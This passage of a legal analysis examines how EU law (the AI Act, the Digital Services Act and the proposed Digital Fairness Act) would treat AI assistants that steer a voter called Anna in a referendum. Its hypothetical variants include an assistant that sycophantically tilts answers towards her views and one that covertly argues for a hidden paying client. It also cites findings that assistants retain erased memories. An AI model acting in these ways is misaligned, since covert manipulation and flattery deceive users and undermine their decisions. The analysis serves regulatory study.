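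Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a "group of persons", and the Commission counts the number of people affected when it assesses significance. It accepts that wider harm to society can compound individual harm, but says the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. On that reading, damage to democracy can make a case more serious, but probably can't replace harm to people's health or finances.

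A court could interpret harm more broadly, since Recital 29 introduces health and financial interests with the words "in particular", which leaves room for other harms, and protecting democracy is among the Act's stated aims. The operator would argue that a ban with such high fines needs a clearer basis than a stated aim and an open-ended phrase. The Commission's preference for narrow readings supports that argument.

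### Exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. The regulator must again show that the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, and that it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But the regulator doesn't have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or prove that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. A system could therefore break this ban with an accurate, openly commercial message that exploits, say, an old person's confusion.

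Article 5(1)(b) covers only the vulnerabilities it lists, though the last category is fairly broad. Recital 29 gives people living in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of that category. Strong political opinions, loneliness and heavy reliance on a chatbot are not on the list, although they may make someone easier to influence. If Anna were destitute and the operator used her fear of eviction to win her vote, the operator could be exploiting her economic situation. If she were a comfortable homeowner, Article 5(1)(b) would not apply, however well the profile predicted her reactions. In either case, the regulator would still need to prove significant harm.

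### Anna's three assistants

The table applies Article 5(1)(a) to the rent referendum and assumes that the assistant does not invent evidence.

| Element | Variant A: adapted to ratings | Variant B: hidden client | Variant C: requested advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Arguable, and depends on the company's precautions | Yes | No |
| Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Effect possible | Objective clear | No |
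| Impaired ability to decide | Arguable | Probably | No |
| Different decision | Probably not | Likely if Anna leaned the other way | Not because of any prohibited technique |
| Significant harm | Very hard to show | Hard to show | Very hard to show |

Variant C does not use a prohibited technique, because Anna asked for one-sided arguments and knows she is getting them. She has no duties as a deployer, since the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The company remains responsible for what it supplies, so Anna's request would not excuse the deception if its advocate fabricated studies.

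Variant A might meet the first three elements if the company ignored obvious warnings, but it probably doesn't meet the fourth. Anna already leaned towards the side the assistant favoured, so she would most likely have voted the same way without the assistant. That changes if she would have stayed at home or come across an argument that changed her mind. Even then, the regulator would have to explain how her vote caused significant harm.

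Variant B meets every element except, probably, harm. Suppose the client opposes the cap, Anna switches sides, the cap fails and her rent rises by €150 a month. She loses €1,800 a year, which might well be significant for her. But her single vote did not defeat the cap, so the regulator would have to show that the whole campaign did. It would also have to show that the cap would have kept her rent down, which is part of what the referendum was about.

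The same technique would be much easier to prohibit if the client were a lender, so the ban protects Anna's savings better than it protects her vote. If an assistant used her profile to steer her into a ruinous loan, a regulator could calculate her financial loss from the contract.

Another part of the Act covers variant B more directly. Annex III classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of a referendum, or how people vote in one, and people are directly exposed to its output. The operator would then have to manage risks and document the system, among other duties. These duties would apply alongside the ban and don't depend on proof that a particular voter suffered harm. The European Parliament and Council have postponed the duties until 2 December 2027. Variant A would probably fall outside this category because its provider did not intend to influence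 the vote.

### Whether the ban is too narrow

Article 5(1)(a) protects people's behaviour and decisions. The European Commission considers how people form opinions and beliefs when it assesses whether a system has impaired their judgement. But a breach also requires a different decision and significant harm. A system may therefore change what Anna wants, even covertly, without breaking the ban if she never acts on the new preference in a harmful way.

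Some critics think the gap lies in how the law treats manipulation itself. Cohen (2023) agreed that the law should target hidden influence and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but considered the model in the Commission's original proposal poorly designed for manipulative AI. That proposal covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. Legislators later answered part of the criticism by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques and extending the ban to financial harm, but they kept the requirement of harm.

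This requirement arguably misses what is wrong with manipulation, which is the damage to a person's deliberation that Akbulut and colleagues call process harm. Article 5 depends on outcomes. If Anna supported the cap and now opposes it, her former and new allies will disagree about whether she was harmed or learned something. The ban therefore works least well in politics, where covert influence on many people could matter most.

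Legal certainty is one reason to keep the ban narrow. A breach can cost a company 7% of its worldwide turnover, so the company needs to know in advance what it may do. A ban on shifting preferences would give it little guidance, because researchers don't agree on what a person's preferences would have been without the system. The new bans on sexual images are much easier to apply, because a regulator can examine an image and ask whether the person consented, without separate proof of harm. But a regulator can't tell whether an assistant manipulated someone just by reading the paragraph it wrote them about rent caps.

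But the existing ban isn't very clear either. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, criticised an earlier text of Article 5 for using ambiguous terms and not specifying which manipulation techniques it covered. The final text still doesn't list them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold is high and some of its elements highly subjective. The harm requirement limits the number of cases a company has to worry about, but it doesn't clarify words like "appreciably".

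Free expression is a better reason, because people have a right to receive political arguments, including unfair ones. If a regulator could punish a company for causing the wrong change of opinion, it would have to decide which changes were wrong, perhaps during a referendum in which its own government was campaigning. Cautious companies might make their assistants refuse political questions, and users would then lose accurate information as well as slanted information.

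This argument justifies leaving ordinary changes of opinion unregulated, but it is a weak defence of the operator in variant B, because a rule against hiding a client would not require anyone to judge Anna's vote. The narrow ban is therefore a reasonable way to prohibit harmful manipulation, as long as other rules cover hidden political sponsorship.

### The wider duty for the most capable models

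A separate rule in the AI Act, Article 55, does cover influence on beliefs. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. A general-purpose model, such as the language model inside an assistant, can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate other models as having it.

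The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as a risk from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

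This definition is wider than the ban because it covers beliefs that nobody has yet acted on and does not require a prohibited technique. The Code also highlights long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. An operator that used variant B on a whole electorate would fit the description well, and the model's provider should have considered that possibility before release.

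Variant A fits less easily, because an assistant that drifts towards each user's opinions is not obviously pursuing a strategy. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the Code suggests considering democratic processes, freedom of information and public mental health. But any further risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Sycophancy might not qualify, because Yang and colleagues found it in small models too. Persuasiveness is more likely to qualify, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that it increased with the computing power used in training.

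The signatory first develops scenarios in which the risk could occur, then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Before release, it decides whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it has written itself. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. Outside evaluators must normally also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators.

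The European Commission's Code applies to models, while memory and custom instructions usually belong to the product built around a model. However, signatories must consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model, and test the model under conditions that match its expected use. Without these requirements, the Code could have had a serious gap for user-tuned systems. If a model is intended for a personal assistant, it would therefore be hard to justify testing it for harmful manipulation without including memory.

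Companies and officials are still working out how to test realistically for manipulation. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the taskforce of signatories discussed scenarios involving chatbots, other applications and widely distributed AI-generated content at its third meeting. Google DeepMind (2026) has published the materials needed to repeat its manipulation experiments with human participants, but cautions that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour in real life.

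The duty to assess risk does not prohibit any particular conversation. A provider can comply with it even if its model sometimes changes someone's beliefs. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a provider has complied with the Act.

### Who enforces these rules

National market surveillance authorities were originally the main enforcers of Article 5. The European Parliament and Council have now given the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This should cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If the operator in variant B rents another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise it instead.

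Any affected person can complain, so Anna would not have to wait for an official to notice her case. A national authority that suspects a breach can also ask the AI Office to act, and the office must reply within four months.

The AI Office can demand information, enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can also order a company to explain its system and to keep relevant data. These powers matter in Anna's case because the company holds nearly all the records that would distinguish the three variants. An order to keep those records would help only if the company still had them.

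| Breach | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice under Article 5 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Breach of the duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can also accept binding commitments from a company instead of issuing a finding against it. If a company ignores an order, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

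The Commission's powers over the models themselves have applied since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a systemic risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. It could therefore act on a provider's poor assessment of harmful manipulation without first finding a voter who had suffered significant harm.

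Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their enforcement authorities, but the European Parliament and Council acknowledged in July 2026 that setting them up had taken longer than planned. They also called on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. When the office accepts a company's commitments or finds that the company has broken the rules, it must publish the decision, with the company's name and any penalty.

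## Rules for recommender systems and whether they cover chatbots

To use the AI Act's ban against Anna's assistant, a regulator has to prove a prohibited technique, a changed decision and significant harm. The Digital Services Act's duties apply without such proof. The Act lets companies personalise what people see, but platforms have to explain how they rank information. The largest services must also offer an option without profiling and assess in advance whether they could harm society. Legislators wrote these rules with social media feeds and search results in mind, so it is uncertain how far they apply to an assistant that writes its own answers.

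### What the law requires

Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. A platform must name the criteria that most affect what a user sees, explain why some matter more than others, and list any options users have for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the screen where the ranked information appears. A video site might explain that it ranks clips mainly by how long it expects a person to watch them, and let the user choose to see the newest first.

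Article 38 applies only to the largest services. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, such as a newest-first feed. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to free it from obligations that included offering an option without profiling. The court dismissed the action in November 2025.

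Articles 34 and 35 also apply only to designated services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, providers must assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services. These include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as well as risks to fundamental rights, public health and mental wellbeing. Legal information can also contribute to these risks. Providers must then take reasonable and proportionate measures to reduce the risks, such as changing the criteria behind personalised recommendations, and must consider how each measure affects freedom of expression.

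The articles vary in which companies they cover. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it public at their request, such as a social network or a marketplace. Search engines are a separate category.

| Duty | Online platforms | Search engines |
|---|---|---|
| Not to design an interface that deceives or manipulates users (Article 25) | All but the smallest firms | Not named |
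| To state the main parameters and options (Article 27) | All but the smallest firms | Not named |
| To assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Very large only | Very large only |
| To offer an option without profiling (Article 38) | Very large only | Very large only |

A chatbot that counts only as a search engine is therefore not subject to the duty to explain its parameters or to the article that comes closest to a general ban on manipulation.

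### Whether writing an answer counts as recommending

The European Parliament and Council define a recommender system as a "fully or partially automated system used by an online platform to suggest" specific information to users or prioritise it. The definition covers a user's search results and systems "otherwise determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed".

An assistant that searches the web for Anna, picks a few pages and cites them in some order fits this definition well. It is less clear whether an assistant recommends anything when it composes an answer from what the model learned in training. On a wide reading it does, because the definition refers to information in general, not just posts or web pages. An assistant that opens its answer with five arguments for the rent cap and mentions one against it in the last sentence has determined their prominence.

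On a narrow reading, a system can only suggest or prioritise items that already exist. The rest of the law partly supports this reading, because it regulates intermediaries, which mostly carry or store information that other people supply. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, discuss an argument by Hacker and colleagues (2023) that users request text from a language model but can hardly be said to provide it, since the model produces it.

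The narrow reading leads to odd results. An assistant that showed Anna extracts from three newspaper articles would be recommending, but one that paraphrased them would not, even though the selection would shape her picture of the debate in the same way. The wide reading suits the purpose of the law better, but it stretches the word "displayed" when the problem is an argument the assistant left out.

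The words "used by an online platform" are a further obstacle. Taken literally, they mean that a search engine cannot have a recommender system, so Article 38 would require nothing of it. Legislators evidently intended Article 38 to cover search engines. A text of September 2022 named only platforms in that article, but the published version, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, adds very large search engines. The European Parliament also describes the duty as covering both in a summary. A court would probably try to give the added reference to search engines some effect.

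The duty to assess risks does not depend on whether a chatbot counts as a recommender system, because it also covers "any other relevant algorithmic system". A language model that answers political questions for millions of people should qualify if it is part of a service that the law covers.

### How ChatGPT became a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were already in the category. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that Google had declared 364 million monthly EU users for Search and Microsoft 119 million for Bing. OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million is about three and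 a half times the threshold for designation. The companies supply these figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they were calculated.

ChatGPT had passed the threshold long before. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users over the six months to September 2025. In February 2026, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* reported that the Commission hoped to finish its procedure by the end of March. The open question, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, was whether a generative assistant could count as a search engine.

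The law defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject. The service may present the results in any format. The European Commission's public reasoning is short. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that this hybrid service qualifies as a search engine.

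Lorente and Gardhouse had argued for the classification more fully six months earlier. Since results can take any format, a written summary with links qualifies just as a list does. ChatGPT's search cannot reach sites whose owners have opted out, but the words "in principle" allow for such gaps, and Google's index is incomplete too. People can also make ChatGPT their browser's default search tool. The preamble to the AI Act supports the classification as well, because it states that a chatbot may be used to provide a search engine if it searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer.

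One objection to treating ChatGPT as a search engine is that a search engine must be an intermediary service, and ChatGPT does not obviously fit any of the three kinds the law describes: services that transmit users' information, store it briefly to speed up transmission, or host it. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT hosts its users' prompts, which it has to store so that a conversation can continue. This is a little strained, because people type a question to get an answer, not to have the question stored. But the same objection would exclude Google Search, which the law plainly covers, so the objection is weak.

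A better objection is that much of what people do with ChatGPT isn't searching. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses web search for 46% of queries. They argue that even its other answers resemble search results, because the model retrieves knowledge stored in its parameters. That argument goes too far, because a model trained on an old copy of the web does not search websites. If retrieving stored knowledge were enough, it would also be hard to say which question-answering programs were not search engines. The Commission's announcement mentions web search and does not rely on this broader argument.

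Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) favours designation but warns that compliance costs could entrench the biggest companies. It cites estimates for one large platform that range from $150 million to €260 million a year. These costs may be a reason to simplify the duties, but they don't affect whether ChatGPT meets the definition.

The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies OpenAI, which must complete its first risk assessment by then. If the Commission did so on the day of the announcement, that period ends on 31 December 2026. PPC Land gives the end of December as the deadline, while the European Commission's announcement and the law firm Pinsent Masons, in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, give January 2027, which is practically the same. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives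 the end of November, which would be only three months and is probably a mistake.

### Whether ordinary conversation is covered

The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid because it both converses and searches. The 159.1 million people use the search feature, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that they are only some of ChatGPT's EU users. When Anna asks about the rent cap, the model may search the web or answer from its training and her stored profile, and she may not notice which it has done.

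The preamble to the EU law appears to limit the designation. If a provider offers some services that the law covers and others that it doesn't, the rules should apply only to the covered ones. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messaging. If conversation and search are separate services in the same way, OpenAI would have to assess only the risks of search.

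However, Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably such a system. The Commission says it gains powers to examine the functionalities behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system", but has not announced whether this includes ordinary chat.

The comparison with Snapchat is not very close. Snapchat's private messages have little to do with the public part of the app, whereas in ChatGPT the same model writes answers with and without search, and the same memory can shape both. OpenAI has said that memory can affect search queries. The model and the memory should therefore count as related systems at least when they influence a searched answer, and a company that examined them for that purpose would learn much of what it needed to know about answers written without search.

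It is less clear whether OpenAI must also reduce a risk that arises only in conversations without a search. If the duty covered only conversations with a search, Anna's protection would depend on whether the model ran one during her chat. Companies would also have a reason to answer political questions without searching, even though searching may produce better answers. These are good arguments for reading the rules broadly, but the Commission has not yet had to defend such a reading in court.

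Lorente and Gardhouse call ChatGPT a hybrid in another sense. They consider it partly an online platform because paying users can build customised versions, called custom GPTs, and publish them for every registered user to find. If they are right, Article 27 would apply to this part of the service regardless of its size. It would most naturally cover how ChatGPT ranks and suggests custom GPTs, so Anna would learn why she saw one referendum adviser above another, but not why an adviser left out an argument.

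### What Anna's assistant would have to change

Suppose that Anna's assistant has the same status as ChatGPT and that the duties already apply. In variant A, where the assistant adapted to her ratings, the provider would have to assess whether personalisation was narrowing the range of arguments people see before a vote. It could give the same referendum question to invented users with different stored opinions and compare the answers. If supporters and opponents of the cap each received only arguments for their own side, the provider would have found a foreseeable effect on civic discourse. It might then keep political views out of memory, or stop using ratings to adapt answers to political questions.

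Article 34 fits variant A much better than the AI Act's ban on manipulation does, because nobody would have to show that Anna changed her vote or suffered significant harm. The provider must also repeat the risk assessment before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks, and a new memory system could well be such a feature. Slaughter and May expect this to be demanding for AI companies because their models and features change quickly.

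The weakness is that the provider makes the first judgement. It might conclude that its assistant is only slightly one-sided, or that forcing in counterarguments would interfere with users' freedom to receive the information they want. Outside auditors and the Commission can challenge that judgement, and the provider must keep its supporting documents for at least three years. But enforcement is slow. PPC Land reports that the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, two years after designating it. A similar case about Anna's assistant would end long after the referendum.

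In variant B, a large provider that sold its users' votes to a hidden client would fairly clearly breach its duty, because it would be creating the risk it is required to reduce. But the operator may well be smaller. The threshold of 45 million users applies to the EU as a whole, so an assistant used by every adult in a country of 5 million people would still fall far below it. An operator that rents its model from a designated developer doesn't take on the developer's status either. These rules are therefore least useful where a small company targets a single national vote.

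In Variant C, the provider has little reason to intervene because Anna asked for an advocate. The provider might still study what happens when many people ask for one.

### The main parameters of an assistant

PPC Land writes that ChatGPT's designation means its ranking parameters must be disclosed, but Article 27 does not name search engines. OpenAI will have to address the same subject in its risk assessment, but that is different from explaining it plainly in the terms and conditions. What such an explanation would contain still matters, because a court might one day treat assistants as platforms or legislators might extend the article.

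| What shapes the answer | What an explanation could tell Anna | What she could change |
|---|---|---|
| Her question and the current chat | Wording that reveals her opinion can affect which arguments appear | She can rephrase or start again |
| Memory and custom instructions | Her stored support for the cap affects the selection | She can edit them or switch them off |
| Her past ratings | Approving one-sided answers leads to more of them | Nothing, unless the company offers a reset |
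| Web sources | The assistant favours some kinds of page | She can ask for others |
| The operator's system prompt | The operator has set a tone or a position | Nothing |
| Training of the shared model | Raters and written guidelines favoured some kinds of answer | Nothing |

Article 27 also requires reasons for the relative importance of the parameters. The operator of a feed can often give these from its ranking formula. A language model has no such formula, so its developer can't read off how much of an answer came from Anna's profile. But the developer can estimate this by running the same questions with and without memory and counting how often an argument appears or disappears. If testing supported it, a sentence such as "Your saved political views change which arguments we include in about one answer in five" would be informative. Companies may prefer to say "We use your data to provide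 relevant answers", which would tell her almost nothing.

### An assistant without profiling

A social network can offer an option without profiling by showing the newest posts. The equivalent for an assistant is less obvious, because much of its information about Anna comes from what she writes in the current chat.

Under the strictest reading, the assistant could not draw any conclusions about Anna, even from the message she had just sent. If she wrote that she was a tenant who feared eviction, it would have to ignore that, which would make it useless for most personal questions. A looser reading would let it use everything she had ever told it but no inferred traits. This would allow a stored note that she supports the cap, the kind of note most likely to tilt an answer about the referendum.

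The most workable option is a middle one, in which the assistant would use the current conversation and any instructions Anna had deliberately given it, but not memory of earlier chats, an inferred profile or personal ratings. Existing products come close to this when a user switches memory off. The switch would have to work, however, and in tests by Jarin and colleagues, ChatGPT still disclosed some erased details.

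A single switch for the whole account would also be too coarse, since Anna may want the assistant to remember her allergies but not her politics. A button beside each answer that rewrote it without her profile would let her compare the two versions. If the second version contained three new arguments against the cap, she would learn more about her assistant than from a general explanation. Article 38 requires an option but not such a comparison, so a company could comply with a less visible setting.

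Even a good option without profiling would remove only part of the slant. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models without a profile still agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study favoured people's own side after they revealed it in the chat. An assistant without profiling can still flatter Anna if she asks a leading question.

### Why the AI Act does not list recommender systems as high-risk

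In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament proposed putting the recommender systems of very large social media platforms on the AI Act's high-risk list. This would have added requirements for data quality, technical documentation and human oversight. The final Act, agreed that December, left these systems off the list.

The main reason appears to be that the platforms already had to assess and reduce the risks of their recommender systems under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act's preamble applies the same reasoning to AI that companies build into designated platforms and search engines. If a company meets the risk-management duties of the Digital Services Act, regulators should presume that it has met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the earlier law does not cover.

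This division is sensible for the largest services, where two similar assessments would mostly produce more paperwork. But it means that selecting political information for millions of people does not by itself make an assistant high-risk. The AI Act's separate entry for elections and referendums covers systems intended to influence votes, which helps with variant B but not variant A. The Parliament's proposal wouldn't have filled that gap, because it covered only user-written posts on social media.

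### China's switch and editable tags

China has regulated recommendation algorithms directly since 1 March 2022, under provisions issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies. The provisions define algorithmic recommendation to include algorithms that generate or synthesise content, as well as those that rank, filter or personalise it. Composing an answer therefore counts as recommending in China, while in Europe this is an open question.

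Article 17 of the provisions requires a provider to offer users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. If a user switches it off, the provider must stop immediately. The provider must also let users select or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that it uses for recommendations. Unlike the duty in Article 38 in the EU, these duties have no threshold of 45 million users.

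Editable tags would suit Anna better than a single switch, because she could delete "supports the rent cap" and keep "vegetarian". The memory settings of current assistants already resemble this, but a list of tags is less useful when it is incomplete, and Jarin and colleagues found that assistants can retain more than they display. Tags also work poorly when the system stores its profile as a long string of numbers.

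The Chinese provisions also require providers to promote "mainstream values", and services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities. The provisions can thus give users more control over personalisation than the EU guarantees, but they also give the state far more control over what everyone sees. The EU could adopt the tag controls without the promotion and registration requirements.

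## Consumer protection, companion-chatbot and advertising rules

EU consumer law also covers operators with fewer than 45 million users, which are too small for the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the current Unfair Commercial Practices Directive as a general safety net that covers any business targeting consumers in the EU, wherever it is established. Regulators also don't have to prove significant harm. However, the directive protects Anna's decisions as a customer, so it doesn't cover how she votes.

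### What makes a commercial practice unfair

The directive applies to traders, meaning people or firms acting for business purposes. A commercial practice is anything a trader does, omits or communicates in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and digital services count as products. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer it reaches. Distorting behaviour means impairing consumers' ability to make an informed decision so much that they take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

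The directive covers two main types of unfair practice, misleading and aggressive. A trader can mislead by leaving out information that the average consumer needs, or by hiding the commercial purpose of a message. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, and a regulator need not show that these have any effect on consumers.

A transactional decision is a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that the term also covers closely connected decisions, such as going into a shop. Commission guidance from 2021 extends the term to the decision to keep using an online service.

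| What Anna decides after talking to her assistant | Is it a transactional decision? |
|---|---|
| To vote against the rent cap | No |
| To pay for another month of the assistant | Yes |
| To keep using the free version | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| To buy tenants' insurance the assistant mentioned | Yes |

In variant B, the operator conceals a paying client, and its arguments against the cap do not promote a product. If Anna only changes her vote, the directive does not protect her. But the operator also provides her with an assistant that she believes is independent. A consumer authority could argue that the operator misled her about this service, and that the average user would have stopped using the assistant if they had known about the client. The case would then concern her decision to keep using the assistant, even though the client paid to influence her vote.

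Variant A is harder to challenge. If the company advertises balanced answers but its own tests reveal one-sided ones, the advertising is misleading. Without such a promise, the authority would have to argue that users need to know how their ratings change the answers. It would also have to link this to users' decisions to keep using the chatbot, and the evidence is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were less keen to return to the more sycophantic chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred approval to condemnation.

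The directive does not prohibit personalisation, but personalisation can still count against a trader. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission's guidance lists factors that can make personalisation unfair, and traders must consider whether a practice affects a clearly identifiable group of vulnerable consumers.

In a policy brief, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that manipulative and addictive designs can systematically undermine users' autonomy and well-being, and they call for consumer law to protect against the full range of unfair digital commercial practices. This protection would probably still not cover Anna's vote, because it would apply only to commercial practices. Legislators could extend the law to political influence, but consumer authorities have little experience of policing it.

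### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to negotiate the text. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force. In *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert reactions, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) give 2030 as the timetable's latest date for the whole law to become binding.

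A regulation applies directly, so it would replace 27 sets of national rules. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes enforcement as the more important reason for the change. The Commission itself can enforce only rules that apply directly, and under the proposal it could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements that affect much of the EU.

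**Manipulative interfaces.** Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing or operating an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it applies only to platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, so it wouldn't matter whether Anna's assistant was a platform, a search engine or neither.

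It is less clear whether the rule covers what an assistant writes. A chatbot's interface is mostly conversation, so an operator that tells its model to hide a client is arguably operating that interface deceptively. But the word "otherwise" suggests that the deception must also concern economic behaviour. The explanatory memorandum supports this reading because it limits the new rules to commercial practices between businesses and consumers. So Article 10 would probably not cover a deceptive argument about rent caps unless it also affected a consumer decision.

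The proposed Digital Fairness Act would add ten deceptive designs to the blacklist, bringing it to 62 entries, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The additions include creating a false impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes these clear limits because proving unfairness case by case has done little to stop such tricks. Under the proposal, the Commission could update only the digital part of the blacklist. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, want it to be able to update the whole list.

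**Profiled advertising.** Article 12 would prohibit advertisements based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses special categories of data. Under EU data protection law, these categories include health, religion and political opinions. A furniture shop could use Anna's taste in chairs to choose which advertisement she sees, but not her stored support for the rent cap.

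In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred a wider rule that would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 omits this ban, as noted on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Suppose Anna tells her assistant that she is lonely and behind on her rent. Neither fact is a special category of data, so Article 12 would not stop a trader from using them to decide when to make her an offer and how to word it. An authority would have to rely on the general rules against unfair and aggressive practices.

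Those rules would introduce a definition of vulnerability that covers disability, age, credulity, and any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough to qualify for protection. Companies can infer passing weaknesses such as exhaustion or distress from behaviour and adapt to them, and many of these would not be grave enough to meet the definition. The objection is especially strong for assistants, because users often tell them about such moments directly.

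**Addictive features.** According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the proposal and a separate one on child safety are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain interactions with AI. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (东方财富网, 2026), a news report on a leaked draft, describes these interactions as involving AI systems that prolong use by simulating human relationships. That description would cover an assistant that pleads with Anna to stay when she says goodnight, but probably not one that only agrees with her about rents.

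Companies would mainly have to let users switch such features off. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it could disrupt business models and users' experience of a service. Domínguez de Olazábal finds this reasoning hard to accept, since people can enjoy a service without wanting a company to keep testing how to hold their attention. Among those who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation, 58% preferred that users opt in. People who answer such consultations are not a representative sample, but the figure weakens any claim that consumers prefer the Commission's option.

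Article 3(3) of the proposal would also make continuing to use a service a transactional decision, a point that now depends on guidance. This matters for free assistants, and it would strengthen the argument that variant B's operator misled Anna into staying.

**AI agents.** Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some of them or none. The law firm William Fry, in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), considers the clause on conflicts of interest the sharpest. If the provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen full autonomy. Anna would learn that a shop had paid for the suggestion of a new sofa, but the agent would not have to disclose who had paid for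 an argument about her rent, because the clause covers only proposed contracts.

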